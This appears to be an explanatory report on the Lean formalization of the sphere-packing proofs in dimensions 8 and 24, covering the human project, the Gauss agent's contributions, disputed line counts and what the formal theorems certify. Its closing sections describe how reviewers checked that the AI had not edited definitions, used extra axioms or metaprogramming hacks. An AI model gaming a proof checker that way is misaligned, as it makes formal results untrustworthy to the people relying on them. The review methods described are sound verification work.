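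Some of this was still missing in February 2026. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2026), a record of discussions among Lean users, Chris Birkbeck wrote on 23 February that Gauss had proved a more general result, that the spaces of modular forms for groups such as Γ(2) are finite-dimensional, and that he and his colleagues wanted it in mathlib eventually. Neither he nor Hariharan and colleagues mention whether the library had the Golay code or a characterization of the Leech lattice. The 8-dimensional project would have needed neither, because its lattice can be defined in one line as all points of 8-dimensional space whose coordinates have an even sum and are either all whole numbers or all halves of odd numbers.

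## March 2024 to January 2026: the human project and Gauss's proof in 8 dimensions

The Lean project that supplied Δ and the dimension formulas grew out of a lecture in Lausanne. On 29 November 2023, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, visited EPFL, the technical university where Viazovska is a professor, and spoke about teaching mathematics to computers. At the reception he introduced her to Sidharth Hariharan, a third-year Imperial undergraduate on an exchange year. Hariharan wondered whether he could learn her proof from her by formalizing it. According to the Sphere Packing Project, the two first met to discuss the idea in late February 2024 and started the project in March.

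According to *Sphere Packing in Lean*, by Birkbeck, Hariharan and colleagues, Viazovska wrote the first blueprint herself at Buzzard's suggestion. She announced the project in Edinburgh on 31 May 2024, and three people soon joined. Christopher Birkbeck, a number theorist at the University of East Anglia, was already adding modular forms to mathlib. Seewoo Lee, a doctoral student at Berkeley, brought his algebraic proof of the inequalities. Gareth Ma, an undergraduate at Warwick, developed most of the basic code about packings. Bhavik Mehta joined that autumn to supervise Hariharan's master's project, which dealt with the magic function. The code stayed private until 13 June 2025 so that outside help would not affect Hariharan's degree. From October 2025, volunteers met weekly for a "packathon", in person at Carnegie Mellon University and on Zoom.

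None of them doubted the theorem. *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (Avigad, 2026) explains that they wanted to understand the proof better and to build libraries that later work could use. So much of their code is more general than a theorem about dimension 8 requires.

### The code before Gauss finished it

By January 2026 the project had about 20,000 lines of Lean. The part about packings covers any dimension. It defines packings and their densities and includes the fact that rescaling a packing leaves its density unchanged. The opening chapter of the Sphere Packing in Lean blueprint, *Sphere packings*, also states that periodic packings can get arbitrarily close to the optimal density in every dimension.

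The team stated the Cohn–Elkies bound for every d as well, with r fixed at 1 and the values f(0) and $\widehat f(0)$ left free. The upper limit on density is then

$$\frac{f(0)}{\widehat f(0)}\operatorname{vol}(B_{1/2}).$$

On the modular side, Birkbeck worked with David Loeffler on the dimension formulas, and the team's construction of $E_2$ went into mathlib. The project also had Lean proofs of Jacobi's identity for the theta functions and of Ramanujan's formulas for derivatives, such as

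$$E_4'=\frac{E_2E_4-E_6}{3},$$

where the prime has the same meaning as in Lee's Serre derivative. These formulas turn the derivatives in Lee's identities into polynomials in $E_2$, $E_4$ and $E_6$. Lee had built most of the machinery for the two 8-dimensional inequalities, but the final proofs were still in preparation.

Hariharan's own part was the magic function, and much of it consisted of estimates that a paper would pass over. *Viazovska's Magic Function in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, 2025) gives an example. In mathlib, an integral that does not converge equals 0 by convention. Even if f ≤ g, the integral of f can still exceed the integral of g when g is not integrable, so one has to prove convergence before comparing them.

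Most of the estimates rest on one theorem. Suppose that the coefficients of a q-series F grow no faster than a power of n, and that the series begins with $q^m$. Then, for Im z > 1/2,

$$\left|\frac{F(z)}{\Delta(z)}\right|\le C\,e^{-2\pi(m-1)\operatorname{Im}z}$$

for some constant C. In 8 dimensions the numerator of φ begins with q², so φ shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-2\pi\operatorname{Im}z}$. Hariharan split the Lean proof into thirteen auxiliary lemmas.

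Another gap concerned the proof that a and b are Schwartz functions. The estimates control them as functions of s = |x|², and only for s ≥ 0. This doesn't make them Schwartz functions of s on the whole line. For example, $e^{-s}$ decays rapidly for s ≥ 0 but grows exponentially as s goes to −∞, so it is not a Schwartz function on the line, although $e^{-|x|^2}$ is one on $\mathbb{R}^d$. Hariharan planned to prove a general theorem that if a function of s is smooth and it and its derivatives decay rapidly for s ≥ 0, then substituting s = |x|² gives a Schwartz function on $\mathbb{R}^d$.

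The project also produced tools for routine work. Lean's standard procedure for numerical calculations, `norm_num`, could not prove that (1 + i)(1 + i³) = 2. Hariharan wrote `norm_numI` with Heather Macbeth and Yunzhou Xie. It splits a complex expression into its real and imaginary parts and passes each to `norm_num`.

### Why the team chose rectangles

In Lean, an integral from −1 to i must have a specific path, whereas on paper the path can be left out because Cauchy's theorem gives the same value for all reasonable paths. Mathlib had Cauchy's theorem only for rectangles with horizontal and vertical sides. A general version refers to the region inside a closed curve, which depends on the Jordan curve theorem, and nobody had proved that in Lean. When Hariharan met Hales in March 2025, Hales first asked how the project would manage without the Jordan curve theorem.

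The solution was to use only paths whose surroundings one can describe explicitly. Hariharan routed the path from −1 straight up to −1 + i and then across to i, and did the same for the path from 1. This turned the four integrals in the definition of each eigenfunction into six.

He then extended Cauchy's theorem to an infinitely tall strip. For a rectangle of height m, the theorem relates the integrals along the two vertical sides, the bottom and the top. As m grows, the integral along the top tends to zero if the integrand does, which leaves a rule for moving a vertical path sideways. Viazovska's argument relies on this rule to show that the six integrals add up to the formula with $\sin^2(\pi r^2/2)$. Tito Sacchi, a student at Pavia, led the work on a Lean proof of that formula at a workshop in Bologna in December 2025.

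### The missing eigenfunction property

Using rectangular paths made one step in the proof that $\widehat a=a$ harder. The substitution w = −1/z turns the path from −1 up to −1 + i and across to i into two quarter-circles, the first from 1 to (1+i)/2 and the second from there to i. But the definition of a contains an integral from 1 up to 1 + i and across to i. Matching the two requires moving the path across a region with two curved sides, and no version of Cauchy's theorem in mathlib covered that shape.

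The region also touches the real line at 1, where modular forms have no values. The integrand does tend to zero there along both paths. It contains φ(−1/(w−1)), and

$$\operatorname{Im}\left(-\frac{1}{w-1}\right)=\frac{\operatorname{Im}w}{|w-1|^2}$$

grows without limit as w approaches 1 vertically, so φ shrinks exponentially. But a proof in Lean has to deal with this point explicitly.

Hariharan considered approximating each arc by a staircase. The rectangular theorem would apply to every staircase, and the integrals would converge to the integral along the arc as the steps became smaller. He thought this would be very hard, partly because even defining the sequence of staircases in Lean is awkward. Triangles were another possibility. In June 2025 he expected this part of the proof to be a challenge whichever method was used, and he and his colleagues had still not proved it in Lean when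 Gauss began its final run.

### AI contributions and a long silence

AI companies began to approach the team in autumn 2025. Harmonic offered its system Aristotle in late October. Contributions made with Aristotle followed within weeks, and Pietro Monticone submitted most of them. Cameron Freer, a research scientist at MIT who had written a set of Lean skills for Anthropic's Claude, made 36 submissions after the Bologna workshop. The maintainers had accepted 16 of these when they wrote their history of the project.

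The maintainers also experimented with AI. In January 2026, Birkbeck used Claude Code with Freer's skills to prove a version of the residue theorem, and Hariharan used Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini and GPT-5.2 to prove that periodic packings suffice in every dimension.

The team had also wanted to compare AI systems at the Bologna workshop. They planned to give each system informal proofs of three tasks from the project, along with the code and mathlib, and run it themselves for a limited time. Only one company was willing and able to give them access to its model, so they postponed the comparison.

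Math, Inc. contacted the team soon after Harmonic did. At a meeting with Jared Lichtman and his colleagues from the company, the team learned that Gauss had already filled 30 of the project's `sorry`s, including a version of a contour integral that had delayed the team for months. According to Math, Inc., this earlier version of Gauss proved facts about modular forms, radial Schwartz functions and packings. The company submitted some of the results, then stopped, and the team heard nothing for more than two months.

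Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. later said in Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work* that the company was too small to improve Gauss and work on the sphere-packing project at once, so it concentrated on Gauss. It then tested the new version on the 8-dimensional proof, and the complete formal proof that resulted surprised even the company.

The human team did not know this. On 21 January 2026 they gave a talk at an online Lean meeting. The abstract, *Progress on the Sphere Packing Project* (Hariharan, Lee and Birkbeck, 2026), lists "the problems that still remain" among the talk's topics. At 10 p.m. on 29 January, Jesse Han, the chief executive of Math, Inc., emailed Hariharan to suggest coffee in Pittsburgh the next day. Hariharan brought Avigad, his doctoral adviser. Han first asked for help with the 24-dimensional case. Hariharan suggested finishing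 dimension 8 first, and Han replied that Gauss had finished it.

### Five days

Gauss started from the blueprint and the existing Lean code and produced a sorry-free proof of the 8-dimensional theorem in five days. The project grew from about 20,000 lines to 80,000, and later compression reduced it to 60,000. (Math, Inc. puts the code before the 24-dimensional work at 70,000 lines.) The company also reports that the human team had expected to need another six months with existing tools.

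EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* credits Gauss with helping to complete "certain intermediate steps", which understates its contribution. Gauss closed every remaining gap, including one the team had been unable to close since at least the previous summer. But its three-quarters share of the lines overstates its share of the work, because it often repeated itself and re-proved results already in mathlib. People supplied the definitions, the plan and much of the theory. The run therefore shows that Gauss could finish a well-prepared project, but provides little evidence about whether it could have formalized Viazovska's paper alone.

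For the eigenfunction property, Gauss used the Poincaré lemma instead of staircases. If f is holomorphic, the Cauchy–Riemann equations say that the expression f(z) dz is "closed", a condition on its partial derivatives. The lemma states that on a suitable region without holes, such as a convex one, every closed expression is the differential of some function F. Consequently

$$\int_\gamma f(z)\,dz=F(\text{end of }\gamma)-F(\text{start of }\gamma)$$

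for every path γ in the region, and it no longer matters whether γ consists of arcs or straight lines. Gauss applied this to a wedge-shaped set, with separate files for a and b. The team would like to extend the argument to a broader class of paths.

### What a 24-dimensional proof could reuse

The general parts of the finished code apply in 24 dimensions with little or no change. For the Cohn–Elkies bound, a rescaling is enough. If f is the 24-dimensional magic function, then g(x) = f(2x) is at most 0 for |x| ≥ 1, with g(0) = 1 and $\widehat g(0)=2^{-24}$. The bound becomes

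$$2^{24}\operatorname{vol}(B_{1/2})=\operatorname{vol}(B_1)=\frac{\pi^{12}}{12!},$$

as it should.

Hariharan's estimate for F/Δ also works when the denominator changes to Δ², because one can apply it twice. The numerator of the 24-dimensional φ begins with q³, so dividing it by Δ gives a bound of order $e^{-4\pi\operatorname{Im}z}$. Multiplying this by the estimate for 1/Δ, which is of order $e^{2\pi\operatorname{Im}z}$, gives a bound of order $e^{-2\pi\operatorname{Im}z}$, the decay that the construction needs.

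The contours are the same in both dimensions, since −1, 0, 1 and i play the same roles, but the integrands differ. In 24 dimensions, the factor z² in front of φ(−1/z) becomes $z^{10}$, and the Fourier transform of a Gaussian contributes a factor of $z^{-12}$ instead of $z^{-4}$. Any lemma that refers to the 8-dimensional integrands by name needs a new version, even where its proof is nearly identical.

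| Part of the proof | Reusable from dimension 8 | New in dimension 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Packings | Definitions, rescaling, reduction to periodic packings | The Leech lattice, its minimum length 2 and its density |
| Cohn–Elkies bound | The whole theorem, with Poisson summation | Only the rescaling by 2 |
| Modular forms | $E_2$, $E_4$, $E_6$, Δ, theta functions, their transformation rules and derivatives, dimension formulas | φ, ψ_I, ψ_S and ψ_T, with weights −8 and −10, and the first terms of their series |
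| Schwartz property | The estimate for F/Δ and the passage from the half-line to $\mathbb{R}^d$ | Bounds for the new integrals |
| Eigenfunction property | The paths, the transform of a Gaussian and the Poincaré-lemma argument | The identities for the new integrands |
| Roots and special values | Cauchy's theorem for tall strips | The sine formula for r > 2, the poles at r² = 0, 2 and 4, and the value 1/156 at √2 |
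| Inequalities | The Serre derivative and the tools for signs on the imaginary axis | Three inequalities in place of two, and the argument for $\widehat f$ below √2 |
| Uniqueness, if wanted | The dimension formula for weight 12 | The roots of f beyond r = 2, the step from an optimal packing to a lattice, Conway's argument and the uniqueness of the Golay code |

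## February 2026: two weeks on the 24-dimensional case

On 30 January, Jesse Han asked the human team to help with dimension 24, so he evidently thought Gauss would need them. Gauss seems to have finished without their help less than four weeks later. Avigad writes that the 24-dimensional proof builds on the 8-dimensional one but came "without additional input from the team".

Math, Inc. says the run took two weeks but gives no start or end date. According to the Sphere Packing Project, the sorry-free proof appeared while the maintainers were still checking the 8-dimensional code, which they had begun to review after the meeting. They agreed to a joint announcement once that code satisfied them, and the announcement for dimension 8 followed on 23 February. The 24-dimensional proof was therefore probably complete by then, so the run probably began by about 9 February. If it began after the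 meeting, it ended between 13 and 23 February. Han's request doesn't establish when the run began, since Gauss could already have been at work when he made it.

According to Hales, Math, Inc. announced the 24-dimensional proof about a week after the 8-dimensional one. A reader posted the announcement to the discussion site Hacker News on 2 March.

### What Math, Inc. discloses about Gauss

*Automatic Textbook Formalization* (2026) cites the company's first announcement of Gauss, *Introducing Gauss, an agent for autoformalization*, from September 2025. An agent here is a language model that works on a task over many steps and can use other software. Its makers say Gauss reasons about the mathematics, searches the literature, writes Lean, runs the compiler and keeps notes.

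Lean's compiler makes long unattended runs feasible. If an agent cites a lemma that does not exist or skips a case, Lean rejects the proof and reports where it failed and what remains to be proved. The agent can then try again without waiting for a person to find the mistake. Avigad notes that many systems of this kind combine the ordinary mathematical literature with "the strong signal for correctness provided by a formal checker".

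Math, Inc.'s announcement omits the name of the underlying language model, the computing cost, the number of agents and any account of what people did while Gauss was working. The Sphere Packing Project describes the version of Gauss behind the 8-dimensional proof as significantly more powerful than the one its maintainers had seen in the autumn, but does not explain what had changed. Math, Inc. thanks DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, whose expMath programme supported Gauss.

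Without these figures, two weeks is only a measure of elapsed time. One agent running for two weeks is a small experiment, but a thousand running in parallel would use about 38 years of machine time. Avigad complains that the company decided to "throw computational resources" at the 8-dimensional project, which suggests a large effort, but he does not give a number either.

It is equally unclear how much humans steered the work. Hales calls the prime number theorem project a "quasi-autoformalization", but he calls the 24-dimensional proof an autoformalization. Math, Inc. describes the literature searches as autonomous. Neither description rules out smaller interventions, such as restarting a stalled run or choosing the better of two attempts.

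### The claim that Gauss received only the paper

"In this case, we only gave Gauss the paper, nothing else," Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. told Scientific American. This seems right as far as the plan of the proof is concerned, because the human team's blueprint, which *Formalising Sphere Packing in Lean* makes available, is for dimension 8. In dimension 24, Gauss had to choose which intermediate statements to prove and in what order.

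"Nothing else" is too strong if taken literally, because Gauss was extending existing code. Math, Inc. reports that the 24-dimensional work took the code from 70,000 lines to about 200,000. The original 70,000 lines contained the general theory that the 8- and 24-dimensional cases share, and a complete proof with the same structure as the one Gauss had to write.

Cohn and his four coauthors had a similar advantage in 2016, since they were building on Viazovska's argument, as their abstract says. This is partly why their paper is short. It takes the Cohn–Elkies bound from the 2003 article and relies on the standard literature for the properties of the Leech lattice. An agent with only the paper would have had to reconstruct all of this, but Gauss already had the bound in Lean and could look up the rest.

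Gauss's training data may also have included much of the material, since the proof had been public for almost ten years, along with lectures and surveys that explain it. "Only the paper" is therefore a poor description of what Gauss had to work with. Even with that background, a formal proof isn't easy, because Lean requires every step in a form it accepts, which is far more than an outline of the argument.

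Poiroux acknowledged how much depends on existing code. For many areas, he said, "the building blocks are still missing in Lean", and the company could not formalize proofs there at the time. Sphere packing had them by then, largely because the human team had spent almost two years on it.

The run is good evidence that Gauss could plan a long formal proof without a human blueprint, which the 8-dimensional run could not show. It is weaker evidence that Gauss could have built the underlying theory, because most of the general theory had already been formalized when the run began. A cleaner test would have given Gauss the paper and mathlib but not the 8-dimensional code.

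### Steps that a formal proof has to fill in

Math, Inc. says that Gauss proved "numerous important facts" about modular forms, discrete geometry, contour integration and Fourier analysis across the 8- and 24-dimensional cases. Some of the new work in dimension 24 is visible in the statement of the proof, such as the third inequality and the facts about the Leech lattice. Other work comes from steps that look the same in both cases but take longer in dimension 24.

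One such step is to show that φ, the function used to build the eigenfunction a, shrinks like q high in the half-plane. In 8 dimensions this is almost immediate from the formula, because the numerator is the square of $E_2E_4-E_6$, whose series begins with 720q. In 24 dimensions the numerator is a weighted sum of five products whose series all begin with 1, and their constant, q and q² terms must cancel.

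| Product | Coefficient in the numerator | Constant term | q term | q² term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $E_4^4$ | 25 | 1 | 960 | 354,240 |
| $E_6^2E_4$ | −49 | 1 | −768 | −19,008 |
| $E_6E_4^2E_2$ | 48 | 1 | −48 | −196,128 |
| $E_6^2E_2^2$ | 25 | 1 | −1,056 | 269,568 |
| $E_4^3E_2^2$ | −49 | 1 | 672 | 145,152 |
| **Weighted sum** | | **0** | **0** | **0** |

A computer algebra system does this instantly, and a paper can just give the first term of the result. Besides the arithmetic in the table, a Lean proof has to justify the coefficients of the three Eisenstein series and show that multiplying the functions corresponds to multiplying their series, which involves convergence. The other eigenfunction is easier in this respect because the factor $\Theta_{10}^{20}$ in ψ_S begins with a multiple of $q^{5/2}$, so dividing by Δ² leaves a multiple of $q^{1/2}$ and nothing has to cancel.

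The terms that grow cause similar extra work. To evaluate a near the origin, one has to separate from its integral every term that does not decay. In 8 dimensions there are three of them,

$$\frac{36\,e^{2\pi t}-8640\,\pi t+18144}{\pi^2},$$

and in 24 dimensions there are five, in $e^{4\pi t}$, $t\,e^{2\pi t}$, $e^{2\pi t}$, t and 1. Each needs an exact coefficient and an integral of its own, and the remainder needs an estimate to show that it is harmless. None of this is deep. But it adds up, and without a blueprint nobody had listed these tasks for Gauss in advance.

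### How long the proof is

Published figures for the length of the 24-dimensional proof differ by a factor of four, mainly because they do not all measure the same thing. Poiroux gives around 120,000 lines. Math, Inc.'s announcement gives combined totals for both dimensions. Benjamin Skuse's March 2026 article in IEEE Spectrum gives more than 200,000 lines for dimension 24 alone, and EPFL repeats this figure, citing the article.

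| Lines | What the figure is said to cover | Source |
|---|---|---|
| about 120,000 | dimension 24 | Poiroux, in Scientific American |
| from 70,000 to about 200,000 | both dimensions, before and after the 24-dimensional work | Math, Inc. |
| more than 200,000 | dimension 24 | IEEE Spectrum, EPFL |
| 500,000 | both dimensions, at the peak | Math, Inc. |
| about 500,000, later about 200,000 | dimension 24 | Hales |

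Poiroux's figure and the company's totals roughly agree. Subtracting 70,000 from 200,000 leaves 130,000, and all three numbers are rounded. The starting point is also uncertain, because Hariharan and colleagues put the 8-dimensional code at 80,000 lines before compression and 60,000 afterwards. The figure of more than 200,000 for dimension 24 is almost certainly the total for both dimensions, mislabeled, and Hales's account seems to contain the same error.

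The code peaked at 500,000 lines before Gauss removed duplication and improved the style. Even if 80,000 of those lines were for dimension 8, the 24-dimensional part had about 420,000, and fewer than a third of them remained after this clean-up. The announcement does not make clear whether the clean-up took place within the two weeks, but it calls the whole project "a three-week effort", and five days plus two weeks is already 19 days.

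### Why lines are a poor measure of effort

Math, Inc. presents its progress in line counts: 3,500 in June 2025, 25,000 for the prime number theorem that September, and about 200,000 for sphere packing. It adds that the largest projects by human teams rarely exceed about 500,000 lines and can take a decade or longer. Skuse reports in IEEE Spectrum, in a sentence Hales quotes, that Han sees the beginning of a transformation in which "extremely large-scale formalizations are commonplace".

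On these figures, the 24-dimensional proof is about five times as long as the one for the prime number theorem. The change in how Gauss worked matters more. In September people still had to help it when it got stuck, but in February, by the company's account, it produced a proof from a paper it was given.

The formal proof of Kepler's conjecture offers a tempting comparison. Its 500,000 lines took about 20 years of human work, or one year for every 25,000 lines. At that rate the released 24-dimensional code would represent about five years of work. The version before clean-up would represent about 17. Both versions prove the same theorem and the shorter one is better, so a measure by which the clean-up destroyed twelve years of work cannot be measuring anything useful. (The Kepler project also used other proof assistants, in which a line does not do the same amount of work as a line of Lean.)

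A closer match in length and speed had appeared in January 2026. Hales cites J. Urban's preprint "130k lines of formal topology in two weeks", which reports the autoformalization of large parts of a standard textbook by Munkres. The two projects produced nearly the same number of lines in nearly the same number of days. But a textbook explains its subject from the beginning in small steps, while a research paper leaves out what its readers are expected to know. Urban's project also used a proof assistant based on set theory, so even these line counts are not strictly comparable.

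Experience with the 8-dimensional code supports this. Hariharan and colleagues report that generating the proof was easier than compressing it into fewer lines afterwards. Gauss had written some proofs that ran to hundreds of lines, but its line count also included separate proofs of trivial facts such as 4 = 2 + 2, and of special cases of theorems that mathlib already had in general form. The human team's decision to use rectangular paths took a good deal of thought but added hardly any lines.

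Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, examined the sphere-packing code at a finer scale. The study counts steps in the fully spelled-out proofs that Lean's kernel checks, so it does not depend on how anyone arranged the text into lines. It asks whether the intermediate claims in a proof make it shorter. Suppose that a claim takes p steps to prove and the rest of the proof uses it u times. Proving it once and referring back to it costs p + u + 1 steps, while writing out its proof at every use costs up. Stating the claim separately therefore saves space only if

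$$(u-1)\,p>u+1 .$$

For a claim with a ten-step proof, two uses are enough. A claim with only one use never saves anything, however long its proof.

Aryal found that half of 3,553 sphere-packing proofs of at least ten steps were longer than they would have been without their intermediate claims. In mathlib the share was 13 per cent. In the sphere-packing code, 88 per cent of intermediate claims were used exactly once, compared with 74 per cent in mathlib. The code also repeated reasoning several times that it could have stated once as a named claim. It achieved only 14 per cent of the shortening available from removing such repetition, while mathlib achieved 73 per cent and two human research projects 61 per cent.

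These percentages overstate the problem. A claim used only once can still make a proof easier to follow, and three quarters of mathlib's claims are used only once. The number of extra steps is also modest. Aryal's averages imply that a typical sphere-packing proof has about 26 per cent more steps than the shortest arrangement the method could find, compared with about 2 per cent in mathlib. The steps were arranged differently from those in human code but were of similar kinds.

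The true excess may be larger. About a fifth of the sphere-packing theorems did not compile with the newer version of mathlib that Aryal used, and long proofs are the most likely to break this way. Some of the remaining proofs probably come from the human team, whose code Gauss extended. The method also detects only exact repetition within a single proof. If Gauss proved ten similar lemmas where one general lemma would have been enough, the 26 per cent does not include that duplication.

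## What the two Lean theorems certify

A reader can find out what Gauss's 200,000 lines prove from just the statement of each theorem and the definitions behind it, which in dimension 8 come to a few dozen lines on top of mathlib. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) explains why no program can take over this reading. To check by machine that a formal statement matches an informal question, someone would first have to translate the question into formal language. Checking that translation by machine would raise the same problem, so at some point a person has to judge that a formal object means what mathematicians intend.

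### Packings and density in Lean

People wrote the definitions for the 8-dimensional theorem before Gauss's final run, and Hariharan and colleagues print them in full. The table goes through a slightly shortened version of the definition of a packing.

| Lean | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `structure SpherePacking (d : ℕ) where` | A packing in d dimensions consists of the following four items. |
| `centers : Set (EuclideanSpace ℝ (Fin d))` | A set of points in d-dimensional space, with no restriction on its shape or size |
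| `separation : ℝ` | A real number |
| `separation_pos : 0 < separation` | A proof that this number is positive |
| `centers_dist : Pairwise (separation ≤ dist · ·)` | A proof that any two different centres are at least that far apart |

The last two items are proofs, so nobody can construct a packing in Lean without showing that its balls stay apart.

The word `EuclideanSpace` is essential. Mathlib's type `Fin d → ℝ` also consists of lists of d real numbers, but its distance between two points is the largest difference between corresponding coordinates. Balls under that distance are cubes, which fill space, so the maximum packing density would be 1 in every dimension.

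The set `S.balls` is the union of the open balls `Metric.ball x (S.separation / 2)` over all centres x of the packing S. Because the balls are open, two of them do not overlap even when their centres are exactly `S.separation` apart.

Both Hariharan and colleagues and Birkbeck and colleagues leave out the division by 2 in their prose, giving the balls radius r when the centres are only required to be r apart. The Lean code is right. If it had the same mistake, any packing with no room for another centre, such as the E8 or Leech lattice, would have density 1, because every point of space is less than r from some centre and the balls of radius r would cover everything. The theorem that E8 has the greatest possible density would still be true, but it would reduce to 1 = 1. Testing the definition in one dimension would not reveal the mistake, because the correct answer there is also 1.

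`S.finiteDensity R` is the volume of `S.balls ∩ ball 0 R` divided by the volume of `ball 0 R`, and `S.density` is the `limsup` of this ratio as R grows, which is the upper density that Cohn uses. Both take values in `ℝ≥0∞`, the nonnegative real numbers together with infinity, where every supremum exists. `SpherePackingConstant d` is the supremum of `S.density` over every S in `SpherePacking d`.

### An empty packing, a rescaled one and an irregular one

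The definition of a packing includes the extreme case of an empty set of centres, because the condition on pairs of centres holds automatically when there are no pairs. The empty packing has density 0, so including it does not raise the packing constant, which is a supremum of densities.

Multiplying all the centres of a packing and its separation by the same positive number $c$ gives a new packing. Birkbeck and colleagues show that its finite density at radius $cR$ equals that of the old packing at radius $R$, because both volumes in the ratio are multiplied by $c^d$. Letting $R$ grow then shows that the two packings have the same density.

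Changing only the separation changes the density. The points of E8 with separation √2/2 also form a packing in Lean's sense, with balls of half the usual radius and 1/256 of the usual density. (A separation above √2 is impossible because `centers_dist` would be false.) A reader therefore has to check the declared separation, which should be 2 for the Leech lattice. If it were 1, the density would be too small by a factor of $2^{24}$, and no one could prove in Lean that it equals the packing constant.

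An irregular example is the packing made of only those E8 balls whose centres lie at distances between 2! and 3! from the origin, between 4! and 5!, between 6! and 7!, and so on. At R = 7! the finite density is close to the full E8 value of 0.2537, because all the empty shells so far lie within radius 6!, which makes up only $1/7^8$ of the volume. At R = 8! it is close to 0, because all the balls so far lie within about 7! of the origin. The finite density keeps rising and falling as R grows, so it has no limit. Lean's `limsup` assigns the packing a density of π⁴/384, the same as E8.

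Defining density as a limit superior makes the theorem's upper bound stronger, since it rules out packings that exceed the density of E8 by a fixed amount on arbitrarily large balls, even if they are nearly empty in between. The definition doesn't inflate the maximum, because the density of E8 is an ordinary limit.

The type `PeriodicSpherePacking` adds a lattice to a packing, along with a proof that adding a lattice vector to a centre always gives another centre. It follows that the centres are finitely many shifted copies of the lattice, since only finitely many points can fit into one cell of the lattice while staying at least a fixed distance apart. The type does not include this as a separate condition.

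### The 8-dimensional theorem and its missing number

The main theorem in dimension 8 fits on one line:

```lean
theorem SpherePacking.MainTheorem :
    SpherePackingConstant 8 = E8Packing.density
```

`E8Packing` is a periodic packing with separation √2, and both its lattice and its set of centres are `E8Lattice`. The equation means that no packing in 8 dimensions is denser than this one. This includes irregular packings, because the constant on the left covers them too.

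When Hariharan and colleagues state the theorem in ordinary notation, they add that both sides equal π⁴/384. The Lean version omits this number, so its meaning depends on the definition of `E8Packing`. Groemer proved that some packing always attains the optimal density. If `E8Packing` were defined only as "a packing of greatest density", the equation would follow from Groemer's theorem in any dimension and would contain no information about E8.

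The actual definition of `E8Lattice` instead uses the explicit rule for the coordinates of E8. Lean's *Sphere Packing in R^8*, a version of the project's blueprint, gives a second definition and a proof that the two agree. But a reader has to look at the definition of `E8Lattice` to know that it uses this rule.

A statement of the form `SpherePackingConstant 8 = π⁴/384` would not mention any lattice, so anyone who had checked the definitions of packing and density would know exactly what it meant. The slip about the radius of the balls would make it false instead of trivial. Lean's *Kepler conjecture (optimal sphere packing in ℝ³)* uses this form for three dimensions, stating `Δ 3 = Real.pi / Real.sqrt 18` with a `sorry` in place of the proof. The number alone would not identify the best packing, so the most informative theorem would give both the number and the packing.

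Adding the number π⁴/384 should be easy. The Cohn–Elkies bound gives a numerical upper limit, and Gauss must have shown in some form that the density of E8 equals that limit to finish the proof. The density formula for periodic packings, which the blueprint chapter *Density of Packings* covers, gives the value of `E8Packing.density` as π⁴/384.

### The 24-dimensional statement

Math, Inc. describes the 24-dimensional theorem as a certificate that the Leech lattice achieves the densest arrangement of non-overlapping spheres. The announcement links to the code but does not include the Lean statement, the value π¹²/12!, or a claim of uniqueness. Since Gauss was extending the 8-dimensional code, the theorem is probably the same equation with 24 in place of 8 and a Leech packing in place of `E8Packing`. This is an inference, however, and the announcement would be equally accurate if the theorem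 also gave the value.

An equation of this kind cannot express uniqueness. That would take a separate theorem stating that, for any periodic packing in 24 dimensions whose density equals the packing constant, some combination of scaling, rotation, reflection and translation carries the centres onto the Leech lattice. Cohn and colleagues claim both optimality and uniqueness in their abstract. Without evidence of a Lean theorem on uniqueness, it is safest to assume that the formal proof covers only optimality.

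Such a mismatch is common. In November 2026 Kevin Buzzard published *…and the proof is checked in Lean* on his blog, Xena. The post lists questions to ask about a Lean repository before relying on it, especially if an AI system wrote it. The first is whether the Lean statement matches the informal one. OpenAI had recently released 290 theorems with Lean code, and Buzzard counts about 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper.

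Buzzard also gives an example of a false statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed, but anyone who tried to prove it would discover the mistake, since no proof of a false statement should compile.

A statement that is too weak is harder to notice because it still has a proof. *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026) reports that a set of tail bounds in its own formalizations compiled but had almost no content. The sphere-packing theorem would have had the same problem if it had been stated with balls of the wrong radius.

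The Leech lattice takes longer to define than E8. One can build it from the Golay code or list a basis of 24 vectors with 24 coordinates each, and a reader could easily miss an error among those 576 numbers. The proof provides a good test of them. If Lean has proved that the density of an explicit periodic packing equals the greatest density in 24 dimensions, then by the uniqueness theorem in the 2016 paper, the packing's centres must form the Leech lattice, up to scale and position. Almost any error in the 576 numbers would have made that equation false.

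On Xena, Buzzard makes a similar point about a much harder case, Axiom Math's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what that theorem means, and he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. He writes that Axiom's code proving the statement is by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct. This argument is safer for sphere packing, where the other definitions are few enough to read in an afternoon. But the argument is partly circular for someone who wants to use the Lean proof to confirm the 2016 paper, because it relies on that paper for uniqueness. Including a numerical value in the statement would avoid this circularity.

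### How people reviewed the code

The maintainers of the human project began reviewing Gauss's 8-dimensional proof in a private repository soon after the meeting on 30 January. According to the Sphere Packing Project, they confirmed that Gauss had not modified any existing definitions and that the proof used only Lean's standard axioms. They also ran what they call cursory checks for metaprogramming hacks. David Renshaw, an engineer at the Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics (ICARM), made several manual checks and ran the program lean4checker.

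The first check was the most important, because an AI system that may edit definitions can make almost any theorem easy to prove. New definitions are harmless if only the proof uses them. In *Discussion for Autoformalization* (Hariharan, 2026), Buzzard asked whether Gauss had needed any new definitions. Birkbeck replied that, as far as he could tell, people had written all the key ones. Because the contribution was about 50,000 lines long, he had asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to list the new definitions. It found 161, and those he looked at were mostly basic, such as the set of complex numbers with positive real part.

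Lean can list every axiom on which a theorem depends. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three:

- `propext`, by which two statements that imply each other are equal;
- `Quot.sound`, by which related objects become equal when one passes to a quotient;
- `Classical.choice`, a form of the axiom of choice.

A proof that contains a `sorry` shows an additional axiom in this list, and so does one that relies on `native_decide`.

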